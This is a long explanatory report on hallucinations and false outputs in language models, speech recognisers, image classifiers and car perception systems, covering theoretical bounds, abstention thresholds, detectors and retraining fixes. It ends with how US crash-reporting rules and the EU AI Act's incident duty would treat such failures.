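Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Authors, publishers and libraries mention the same works many times, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. This may also explain the invented titles for Kalai's own dissertation. If so, a chatbot can invent birthdays and references for different reasons.

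### A shared list of causes

The theorem lets researchers check whether known causes of classification errors also cause errors in generated text. Kalai and colleagues discuss five of these causes, and the table adds possible counterparts in machine perception.

| Cause | Example in a language model | Possible counterpart in perception |
|---|---|---|
| Facts without a pattern | A stranger's birthday | A smudged amount on an invoice |
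| A poor model | Counting letters in a word that arrives as larger pieces | A classifier with no label for a deer |
| A problem too hard to compute | Decrypting a message without the key | None obvious |
| Input unlike the training examples | An unusual trick question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead | A silent recording |
| Errors in the training data | Common misconceptions | Wrong labels on photographs |

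"A poor model" covers both a model that can't express the right rule, such as the trigram model, and one that could express it but hasn't learned it.

The last two rows are the best evidence for a shared cause. For errors in the training data, Kalai and colleagues consider the similarity too obvious to need formal treatment.

But two failures on the same list can have different causes. The theorem distinguishes regularities that a model can learn, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Labelling a husky "wolf" is an error of the first kind, like a spelling mistake, because the two animals differ in ways that a network can learn from more photographs.

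### Pictures, recordings and roads

The classifier in the theorem accepts a proposed answer if the language model's own probability for it is above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem therefore relates two error rates of the same model. It doesn't compare a language model with an image classifier, as the word "classification" might suggest.

An image classifier can nevertheless fit into the framework if the picture takes the place of the question and the label takes the place of the answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no way to decline. This bound needs no calibration term:

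error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × error rate of the best judge

Here C is the number of choices. With three labels, the factor is 4/3, so if the best judge made from the classifier's scores is wrong 15 percent of the time, the classifier's error rate is at least 20 percent. "Error rate" here means the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels. If it gives "husky" a score of 0.67 for a photo of a husky, that counts as about a third of an error, even though the top label is correct. The result therefore concerns confidence scores at least as much as the labels people see.

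The proof also assumes nothing about how a model computes its probabilities, so the result is very general but can't identify an internal step that produces false outputs. Kalai and colleagues apply it to models that reason or search as well. The theorem would apply equally to Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku even if Gemma 2's signal for unknown names and Claude 3.5 Haiku's signal for known ones were entirely different mechanisms.

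The theorem fits speech recognition better than object detection, because a recogniser such as Whisper gives a probability to each possible transcript. If the recording is treated as the question, the bound formally covers transcription. But the theorem assumes that questions in training and in use come from the same source. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic even for chatbots, and expect more errors where it fails. A silent recording may well violate it, since Whisper seems to have had few training examples in which the correct output was no text. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, but captions that thank viewers while only music plays are errors when the task is to transcribe speech.

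Even if both assumptions held, the theorem wouldn't make Whisper's invented sentences unavoidable. The only valid transcript of a silent recording is an empty one, which is a rule as regular as a spelling rule, whereas strangers' birthdays follow no such rule. A model that had learned the rule for silence would judge transcripts of silence perfectly, and the bound would fall to zero or below.

Researchers would have to prove much of the theorem again for object detectors. The theorem requires a probability for each complete output, but a typical detector scores each candidate location separately. They would have to turn those scores into probabilities for whole lists of objects, and decide how far a reported location can be from the real one before the list counts as false.

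The judge's test would need changes too. A random false list might put a truck in the sky, which even a poor judge could reject. Lists that contain a plausible shadow would be rare, so the judge could have a low error rate and still accept the shadow. The argument about calibration would also need a new proof, based on the penalty that trains the detector. Engineers choose a detector's threshold to balance missed objects against false alarms, so its reports need not occur in the same proportions as objects in the training data.

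The hardest obstacle is that the theorem requires the input and output alone to determine whether the output is valid. A tilted mirror can produce the same lidar points as a real car, so the same scan with the same list of objects may be right on one road and wrong on another. Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an error. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

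Treating each candidate location as a choice between "object" and "nothing" would avoid most of these problems. With two choices, the factor in the multiple-choice bound is exactly one, so a detector's error rate would be at least as high as that of the best classifier built from its own scores. This is true, but it does little to explain false detections, such as when a car brakes for a shadow.

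### Later theorems about false text

Since calibration leads base models to give false answers, a developer might hope to prevent them by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine this possibility in an earlier and simpler framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a model produces statements without being asked a question. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data "innovation".

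Under the framework's assumptions, a model that innovates, or produces statements absent from its training data, will very probably have some chance of producing false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Any model that produces false statements must also innovate, because all the training statements are true. More training data alone can't eliminate the errors as long as the model still innovates. Poor calibration therefore helps avoid errors only if the model just repeats its training statements, which may include "I don't know".

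The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model that had read that Anna was born in Oslo and that Oslo is in Norway would have no more reason to conclude that she was born in Norway than in Peru. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for perception, where a camera image makes some descriptions far more likely than others.

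Other papers prove limits in more abstract settings. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) concerns membership testing, the task of checking whether an item belongs to a set. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that see example strings from an unknown formal language (a defined set of strings) and must generate more of them. It proves that collections of such languages form a strict hierarchy according to the error rate a program must be allowed. For some collections, no rate below 100 percent is enough. But neither these programs, which learn from examples alone, nor the models in Das and Srivastava's framework have anything like a camera image or a recording to check an output against.

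### A definition with a reference world

All these theorems assume a fixed division between valid and false outputs, and Kalai and colleagues deliberately avoid disputes about where to draw it. Liu and colleagues begin with those disputes. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

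Their definition, in a paper from 2025 that they revised in February 2026, makes researchers state three choices before using the word:

- The reference world is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a source document, official records or the current state of a web page.
- The view is the part of that world that the model can see.
- The conflict policy decides which source prevails when two disagree, for example that a document overrides what the model remembers.

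Given these, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

Their worked examples are a summary, a question about the Nobel Prize, an answer based on retrieved documents and a program that operates a web page. The definition extends to all four kinds of failure:

| False output | Reference world | View | Conflict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
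| A husky labelled "wolf" | The animal in front of the camera | The photograph | The animal's body overrides the snow |
| A shadow reported as an obstacle | The road ahead | Camera images, perhaps with radar or lidar | The actual road overrides any sensor |
| "Thank you for watching" in a transcript | What the speaker said | The recording | The sound overrides likely wording |
| An invented birthday | Birth records | Nothing beyond the question | The records override the model's memory |

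All four outputs now count as hallucinations, but choosing a different reference world can change that. When a mirror creates a false car in a lidar scan, the detector's report is false if the reference world is the road, but may be correct if it is the scan itself. Similarly, "car" is a false label for a deer unless the label only means "the closest of these four classes".

The definition could also put missed objects in the same category as false alarms, although they are opposite errors. If the planner takes an empty list of obstacles to mean that the road is clear, the list counts as a claim. When the detector misses a child, that claim is false, and the definition would class the miss as a hallucination.

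Actions are harder to interpret than words. In the web page example, a program tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm" and "Cancel". Liu and colleagues treat the click as a claim that the button exists. They distinguish this from a planning error, in which the program interprets the page correctly but chooses a bad action. Hard braking shows less clearly what the software registered as true, so it could result from either a hallucination or a planning error. The definition also requires that the user can observe the false claim, and a driver usually sees only the braking.

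### Why the definition leaves the cause open

Liu and colleagues' formal test for hallucination uses only the claims in the output, although they describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling, which sounds like a cause. In one example, a model answers a question about Freedonia, the fictional country in the film *Duck Soup*. It invents a capital, although a retrieved document states that there isn't one, and adds a population of two million, although no source gives a figure. Under the test, the capital is false and the population is unknown, so only the capital makes the answer a hallucination, even though the model may well have made up both details in the same way.

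The paper is also inconsistent about what happens inside the model. Liu and colleagues accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information, and that a model with a poor picture could avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Elsewhere they exclude cases where a model may register uncertainty but has learned to sound confident.

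This matters for invented facts because Gemma 2 showed internal signs of uncertainty before some of its wrong answers. Those answers are hallucinations under the formal test, but applying the exclusion would require examining the network first. The formal test is more practical, but it can't then serve as evidence that all hallucinations come from a faulty internal picture. Liu and colleagues aim to settle what counts as a hallucination, and they contrast this with an earlier definition by Fang and colleagues that focuses on mechanisms.

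The definition could still help researchers find causes, because it lets them keep the reference world fixed and change only the view. Liu and colleagues propose doing this with chess. A program given the position and the rules can automatically check a claim such as "White can capture the queen in one move". Researchers can then show a model the board, the list of moves or both, and see which errors disappear. Driving simulators could allow similar tests, because they store the true position of every object.

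### Objections that Liu and colleagues answer

Liu and colleagues discuss three alternative views. The first, which they associate with Kalai and colleagues, is that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, so models should abstain when their confidence is low. They reply that abstention can prevent a false statement without supplying the missing knowledge. A web program that has no information about the "Submit" button may report that it is stuck, but the form remains unsent. The reply is correct, but it concerns the system's usefulness, and reporting that it is stuck is still better than falsely reporting success.

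Others see hallucination as a failure of memory or access that developers can fix by giving the model the right documents. In the definition's terms, the documents give the model a better view. Liu and colleagues answer that a model can still misread a document or mishandle a conflict between two sources. Documents also don't help much when the model has to infer the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Examples from perception support their reply, since a detector can mistake a shadow for an obstacle even when its image of the road is good.

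Liu and colleagues argue that a common definition is useful even if summaries, factual answers and web programs need different engineering, because a common structure helps to predict which remedies will work where. They say that retrieving documents greatly reduces false answers to factual questions but barely helps when a model has to work out what a piece of code will do. This is a good reason to use one definition, but it is also a reason to doubt that the failures have one cause, because a remedy that supplies missing facts should help wherever missing facts are the problem.

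## Which fixes carry over from one system to another

A program that withholds its doubtful outputs will give fewer false ones, whatever caused the doubt. Abstention is therefore the fix most likely to carry over between systems. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition program should refuse to label an input.

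### When to answer

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and a refusal costs S. If the program has a probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average. That is less than S when p is high enough, so the program should

answer only if p > 1 − S ÷ E

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong label and 2 for a refusal, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.8, and a classifier that gives "husky" a well-calibrated probability of 0.67 should decline. If the penalties are equal, as on tests that give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the threshold is zero and the program should always answer.

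Kalai and colleagues propose that such tests state a threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. "I don't know" therefore scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points less. With these losses, Chow's formula gives a threshold of t.

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds, but the Nature version gives the correct figure. A model that is 70 percent sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering under the misprinted penalty and lose 0.2 under the correct one. Other researchers scale the same rule differently. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer at a threshold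 of 0.85 earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is the ratio of loss to gain that the rule gives at that threshold.

A braking threshold follows the same rule. Let q be the probability that an obstacle is real. Compared with driving on, braking for a real obstacle saves M, the cost of a collision, while braking for nothing wastes B, the cost of a needless stop. Braking pays when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × B, so the car should

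brake only if q > B ÷ (B + M)

In the language test, a right answer gains 1 compared with "I don't know" and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Substituting 1 for M and t/(1 − t) for B gives the threshold t again. But the same rule can produce opposite behaviour, depending on how bad each error is. If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability of a collision is only 1 percent, whereas a medical chatbot with t = 0.9 should say "I don't know" unless it is at least 90 percent sure.

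### A car cannot say "I don't know"

When a chatbot declines to answer, the user can look elsewhere, but a car keeps moving while its software checks a possible hazard. At 65 mph it travels 29 metres every second, and driving on is safe only if the road is clear. Uber's software in Tempe paused for a second, partly to check the hazard, and did not brake during that time.

Designers can give the car an action between driving on and braking hard, such as slowing gently. Suppose these invented penalties: driving on has a penalty of 1,000 if the obstacle is real, braking hard has a penalty of 10 if it is not, and both otherwise have none. Slowing gently has a penalty of 300 if the obstacle is real and 1 if it is not. Driving on then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of a real obstacle is below about 0.14 percent, slowing gently between 0.14 and 2.9 percent, and braking hard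 above that. Slowing gently is the car's closest equivalent to answering "I don't know", but its penalty changes with the speed, the road and the traffic behind.

Long texts present a different problem, because the rule uses one probability and a biography contains many claims. Kalai and colleagues count a response with at least one falsehood as an error, although they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. At t = 0.75, ten independent details that are each 90 percent likely to be right would all pass, but the whole biography would fail because the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. The details are also seldom independent, since a biography with an invented university tends to have an invented year too.

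The probabilities of the word pieces don't measure a model's confidence in a fact. A model might put all its probability on one fact but divide it evenly among 20 ways of phrasing it, so that each sentence gets only 5 percent. Text does have one advantage over a label or a braking command, because a model can leave a doubtful date out of a biography and keep the rest.

### Telling a language model the threshold

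Engineers set a detector's threshold outside the network, whereas Kalai and colleagues want the language model to apply the threshold itself. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four models abstained more when the threshold was higher. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

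Smaller models may hardly use the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models seem to have responded to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

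Moon then made the task easier by showing each model its own answer and stating the probability that the answer was correct. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold and decide whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.037.

Wording matters in larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers then tried 20 prompts, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80 percent at a threshold of 100 percent. A carmaker can raise its detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 without writing a prompt, so it doesn't face this problem.

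Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the language model. In a fresh chat, each model judged whether its own answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into calibrated probabilities, and released only answers whose probability was above the threshold. This clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when the calibration questions came from the test itself, but did worse than the line at 0.75 when the calibration and test questions came from different quiz collections.

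Image classifiers have the same weakness. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling made one network's calibration worse on badly damaged pictures, because they had chosen the temperature using clean ones. In both cases, the conversion from score to probability suited only the kind of input used to fit it. The similarity between vision and text lies in the statistical conditions under which the fix fails, and it doesn't show what happens inside either network.

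### Inputs unlike the training data

Because confidence scores can fail on new kinds of input, engineers often add a monitor that blocks the program's outputs for out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that such a monitor should target errors instead, since a network can be wrong about a familiar picture and can also handle an unfamiliar one correctly.

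The experimenters assembled sets of familiar and unfamiliar pictures so they could simulate a perfect monitor that always told the two apart. When the unfamiliar pictures came from classes the network had no label for, the monitor still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in the median experiment, all of them on familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were made by applying blur, brightness changes or adversarial alterations, and it also blocked many correct labels. For example, one network still labeled 80 percent of moderately brightened pictures correctly, compared with 94 percent of the originals.

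The 7 percent figure probably understates the problem, because each test included a whole set of unfamiliar pictures. Suppose that in everyday use only one picture in 100 is unfamiliar, and the network mislabels 6.3 percent of the others. Among 10,000 pictures, the perfect monitor would catch 100 errors and miss about 624. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch, a test that also works for transcripts and chatbot answers.

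The idea of an unfamiliar input doesn't transfer neatly even from classifiers to detectors. A teapot is unfamiliar to a classifier of huskies, wolves and foxes because it belongs to none of those classes. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* that a detector also learns a "background" class for everything it should ignore. Its listed classes and the background together cover every possible object, so nothing would be unfamiliar by the classifier's definition.

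In one example from a lidar study, a detector labelled a bike rack "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.86. The researchers redefined unfamiliar objects as those outside the training examples of the listed classes, and adapted several monitors from image classification. Different monitors worked better on different kinds of unfamiliar object, so the best one for photographs may not be the best for lidar.

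For language models, an unfamiliar name is roughly equivalent to an unfamiliar picture, and Gemma 2 has internal features that respond to unfamiliar names. Like the picture monitors, these features miss errors that involve familiar inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku made this kind of error when it recognized Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with a paper he did not write.

### A false-answer detector that works in one domain

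Other methods examine the finished answer instead of the question. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, sorts false answers into three types, depending on whether the model ignored a document it was given, invented foreign-sounding content such as a non-existent institution, or got a detail wrong in an otherwise suitable answer.

The detector for invented content uses a separate network to turn the question and the answer into points in a 768-dimensional space, where texts on similar topics lie close together. It then compares the direction from question to answer with the average direction for a set of verified answers. A large difference suggests that the answer may be invented.

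Marín first tested this on HaluEval, a collection of false answers that language models had written on request. When the verified answers came from the same kind of text as the test, the detector picked the false answer from a random pair of one true and one false answer between 68 and 99 percent of the time. When they came from another kind, the figure generally fell to about 50 percent, the rate for guessing. A detector given verified answers from dialogue and tested on factual questions was right only 38 percent of the time. The average directions for the different kinds of text were almost at right angles to each other. If one detector can't cover both dialogue and factual questions, it is unlikely that one could cover both chatbots and the perception systems in cars.

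Marín blames the benchmark. A model asked to make something up may write in a recognisable style, and the detector may have learned that style. On 142 false answers about finance, medicine and law that Marín's team wrote, the detector scored 96 percent and lost only 3.8 percent when it moved between subjects. But the team wrote those answers to be typical inventions, which probably made them easier to catch. On three independent collections, the detector scored between 58 and 70 percent, even with verified answers from the same collection.

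A direction learned from one of those collections did not always work on another. One learned from ExpertQA, which covers 32 specialist fields, worked as well on FELM, another fact-checking set, as the direction learned from FELM itself. Directions learned from a set of biographies did worse than guessing on both. Another version of the paper uses 212 answers by a single non-expert. In that version, a simpler geometric test caught 88 percent of false answers in ordinary explanatory subjects but only 57 percent in text that follows a template, such as contract clauses or program code.

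*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* also found that such detectors are sensitive to changes of subject, such as from maths to history. But a simple normalisation recovered 34 points on the same 100-point scale, so some of the apparent difference between domains may come from how the texts are written and measured. These detectors also use no data from inside the model that wrote the answer, so even a complete failure to transfer would not prove that the errors had different causes.

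The detector fails altogether when a suitable answer contains a wrong detail. On pairs of true answers and common misconceptions, it was right 53.5 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. An invented birthday, for example, has the same form as a real one. Guérin and colleagues' perfect monitor failed for much the same reason, since a mislabelled picture can look just like the training pictures. In both images and text, checking for resemblance to known good examples misses these errors, and the remedy is to check against something else.

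### Evidence from a second source

A second source helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In an example with invented figures, a camera system assigns a 60 percent probability to a truck ahead, or odds of 3 to 2. The radar misses 10 percent of real trucks and returns nothing for 95 percent of shadows. If it returns nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.10/0.95, and the probability of a truck falls to about 14 percent. A second camera that mistakes the same shadows for trucks would leave the probability at 60 percent. Tesla's removal of radar could therefore plausibly have made its cars brake for shadows.

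Adding another network is a weaker check. Huang and colleagues noticed that several lidar detectors consistently mistook the same odd objects for cars or people. Extra evidence doesn't help if the software discards it, as Cruise's software did with correct laser measurements of a bus.

A voice activity detector helps a speech recogniser for a different reason. It analyses the same recording, so it adds no new measurement, but it doesn't write text and so hasn't learned to predict what people say next. In the 2025 tests by Barański and colleagues, a good detector removed most of Whisper's errors on speech with added noise.

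Document retrieval works differently from checking one source against another. A language model asked for a stranger's birthday has no evidence to check, and a retrieved document supplies it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces false answers, but they note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help a model count the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

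A language model can even check itself. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each of the four leading models answered a question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. This reduced errors in every model. It also reduced accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score of every model at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model used its two answers to choose the better one.)

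Comparing a language model's repeated answers can catch errors because a model that lacks a fact tends to guess differently each time. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, any two have a 1 in 365 chance of matching. Running an object detector twice on the same image would normally repeat the error. The method also misses misconceptions that the language model has learned well, since the model will give the same false answer each time.

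### Retraining and changes inside the network

The training fix that carries over most widely is adding examples for which the right output is nothing. Noise images helped an image classifier, noise with blank transcripts helped Whisper, and examples of refusals helped Gemma 2, though these are only loosely the same fix.

Training a system to withhold output works for a slightly different reason in text generation than in speech recognition. Noise contains no speech whichever recogniser processes it, so researchers can share a collection of noise recordings with blank transcripts. In text generation, whether "I don't know" is the right answer to a question about an obscure footballer depends on what the model has learned. Developers therefore have to rebuild much of their refusal data for each model, or they will teach it to decline questions it could answer and to guess at ones it can't.

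Supplying the missing facts instead is not simple either. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a language model on new information reduced its false answers at first but later increased them.

Training a model to obey a stated threshold has had limited success so far. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, on two thresholds, but its decisions did not consistently follow other thresholds. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon fixed in advance, mainly because its choices did not match the rule it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model for every threshold. It describes an earlier attempt that failed, apparently because using thresholds from the whole range made the training signal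 too noisy.

Fixes that change a network's internal numbers are the most specific to one system. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features to steer in both Whisper and Gemma 2, so the tool carries over, but a feature for unfamiliar names is no use in an audio encoder. A fix can also fail to carry over from one kind of error to another within the same model. Disabling ten attention heads in a vision-language model nearly stopped it from repeating a false count in the prompt, but hardly affected its answers to neutral questions about absent objects. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts what such a model would say without the picture, has no obvious use when a chatbot invents a birthday, because the chatbot was not given a picture.

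### Fixes by system

A dash marks a combination for which none of the studies discussed offers a direct result.

| Fix | Image classifier | Object detector in a car | Speech recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | Works if the scores are calibrated for that kind of picture | Same rule, but every choice has a cost | Whisper's default filter can keep fluent text despite signs of silence | Small models mostly ignore a stated threshold; an external one needs suitable calibration |
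| Detecting unfamiliar inputs or outputs | Catches unlisted objects, misses errors on familiar ones | Needs a new definition of "unfamiliar" | – | Catches some foreign-sounding inventions, misses wrong details |
| Independent evidence | – | Radar could contradict a shadow | A voice detector removes most added noise | Documents supply missing facts but don't fix miscounting |
| Training on "nothing" | Lowers confidence on noise, but not on similar photographs | – | Reduces insertions, sometimes with loss of speech | Refusal examples help, but depend on what the model has learned |
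| Changing internal numbers | – | – | Reduces insertions, often with more transcription errors | Can turn refusals on or off |

The top row is the only one where the same mathematics applies to every entry. The entries in each lower row share a general idea, but engineers need different data, equipment or knowledge of the network to apply it.

### The case for a joint research programme

Cummings has called for a national research programme on hallucinations in all neural networks. The best argument for one is that researchers in separate fields keep running into the same measurement problems. In 2022, Guérin and colleagues warned that good results in spotting unfamiliar pictures could give a false sense of safety. Four years later, Marín found that high scores on a popular benchmark of false answers overstated how well detectors would do on answers that people had written. A joint programme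 might have spread the 2022 warning sooner.

Researchers could develop common methods for fitting thresholds and for checking calibration on new kinds of input. Every field could adopt tests that specify the penalty for an error and include inputs that should produce no detection, transcript or answer, such as empty roads, silent recordings and questions without a known answer. Interpretability researchers could share tools such as sparse autoencoders, though they would need to search for features separately in each network.

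The fixes would mostly have to stay separate. Work on radar, braking rules and predicting other drivers' paths would not prevent invented quotations, and better document search would not stop a car from braking at a shadow. A programme that judged all these projects by one score might favour thresholds, because they reduce false outputs in every system, though they also make each system respond less often. A new sensor or a better set of training recordings can sometimes reduce both false outputs and failures to respond, but only in the system it was made for.

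A programme on false outputs could also direct driving research to the wrong problem. In the 2025 simulations of attacks on driving software, missed objects reduced safety more than any other perception error tested. People don't usually call a missed pedestrian a hallucination, so a grant scheme for hallucination research might fund work on needless braking and neglect missed objects, which are more dangerous.

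The case is therefore stronger for sharing measurements and keeping repairs separate, at least until someone shows that a specific repair carries over. In Zolkepli's best result, training Whisper on both noise and spoken versions of the phrases it tended to invent reduced both invented and missed phrases. Researchers could try the same pairing elsewhere, training a detector on both shadows and dark objects that really are on the road, and a language model on questions about both people absent from its training data and obscure people who appear in it. If both kinds of error fell in all three systems, a joint programme could share a training method as well as a way to measure errors.

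## How safety rules and incident reports sort these failures

Most legal duties to report a failure depend on what happened, such as a death or a collision, because reporting rules have to apply before anyone knows the cause. At that stage, people may know only that a car braked for no visible reason or that a stray sentence appeared in a patient's notes. Some technical standards and research databases sort failures by cause instead, which is more useful for repairs, but the cause is much harder to establish.

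Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a car using driver assistance brakes hard on a clear highway, and the driver behind stops in time. In the second, a speech recogniser inserts a drug that nobody mentioned into a medical transcript, and a nurse notices the error before the patient receives the drug.

### Crash reports in the United States

The main US duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which applies to a list of named manufacturers, developers and operators. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It distinguishes driver assistance, where a person must stay attentive while the car steers and controls its speed, from automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the outcome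 is serious enough:

| Outcome | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an opened air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | By the middle of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | By the middle of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
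| Hard braking without a crash | No report | No report |

Nobody has to report the first case. But suppose the software makes the same mistake and the driver behind swerves instead, hits a barrier and sets off her air bag. The order treats a car as involved in a crash if its braking allegedly contributed to one, even if nothing touched the car, so the company would have five days from learning of the crash to report it.

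Under the fourth row, companies need not report some of the mildest crashes that phantom braking can cause. If a driverless taxi brakes for a shadow and another car runs into the back of it, causing $800 of damage, the company need not report the crash. If the taxi causes the same damage by hitting the car in front, the company must report it. The previous version of the order covered every crash involving an automated driving system, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency wanted to concentrate on the reports that had been most useful to its safety reviews, and it estimates that the changes cut the companies' annual paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours. However, fifty similar minor crashes might reveal a pattern, even though a single one is weak evidence of a defect.

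Even when a crash is reported, the public record may not explain it. The files described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* include the vehicle, the road surface, the object struck and a written narrative. The narrative is where a company would say that its software detected a truck where there was only a shadow, but the company may ask the agency to keep parts of the narrative and the software version confidential. Zoox's cars braked for real cyclists and motorcyclists, but without a detailed narrative, a rear-end crash caused by such braking would look the same in these files as one caused by a false detection.

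The number of reports is also hard to interpret because companies don't have to say how far their vehicles drove. Suppose one company's fleet has 40 crashes in 80 million miles and another's has 10 in 5 million. The first company would report four times as many crashes but have a quarter of the crash rate, with one crash every 2 million miles rather than one every 500,000. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, recommend that developers publish detailed mileage and extra crash data. Waymo already publishes its mileage and would gain from such comparisons, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

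Crash reports for driver assistance are also incomplete, because private owners drive most of the cars that have it and some of these cars send little data back to the manufacturer. A manufacturer can't report a crash it doesn't know about, so one with better data links may appear to have more crashes.

The driver in the first case can still complain directly to NHTSA, which can still investigate incidents without a crash. The Tesla investigation began with such complaints. Its title, "Unexpected Brake Activation", describes what the drivers experienced without specifying a cause. New US rules may take a similar approach. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

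### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many industries. Its *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report any serious incident. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not distinguish between a wrong label and an invented sentence.

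The provider has to consider whether the product as a whole caused the incident, but not which component failed. *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and generally within 15 days. If a patient had received the wrong drug, the maker of the speech recogniser would need to know whether the drug's name came from the program or the doctor, but not whether the fault lay in the encoder or the decoder. If the clinic had deleted the recording, it might be impossible to tell even where the name came from.

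The duty has had little practical effect so far. Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk. The duty covers only those systems, so it probably binds nobody until Section 1 applies.

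Companies also lack final instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns and as a way to hold providers accountable. The final version was still missing when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress after May 2026.

Once the rules apply, neither case will produce a report under Article 73. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to products in Section B of the Act's first annex. Machinery has just moved into that section, and motor vehicles were already there. Vehicle law would therefore govern even a fatal crash after phantom braking.

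The medical case falls outside the duty because the nurse prevented the harm. If she had missed the error, whether the duty applied would depend on how the company had described its product. A program that only writes down speech is probably not high-risk, even in a hospital. One sold as a medical device may be, but Article 73 then requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to medical-device law. Dictation software generally falls outside US medical-device rules too.

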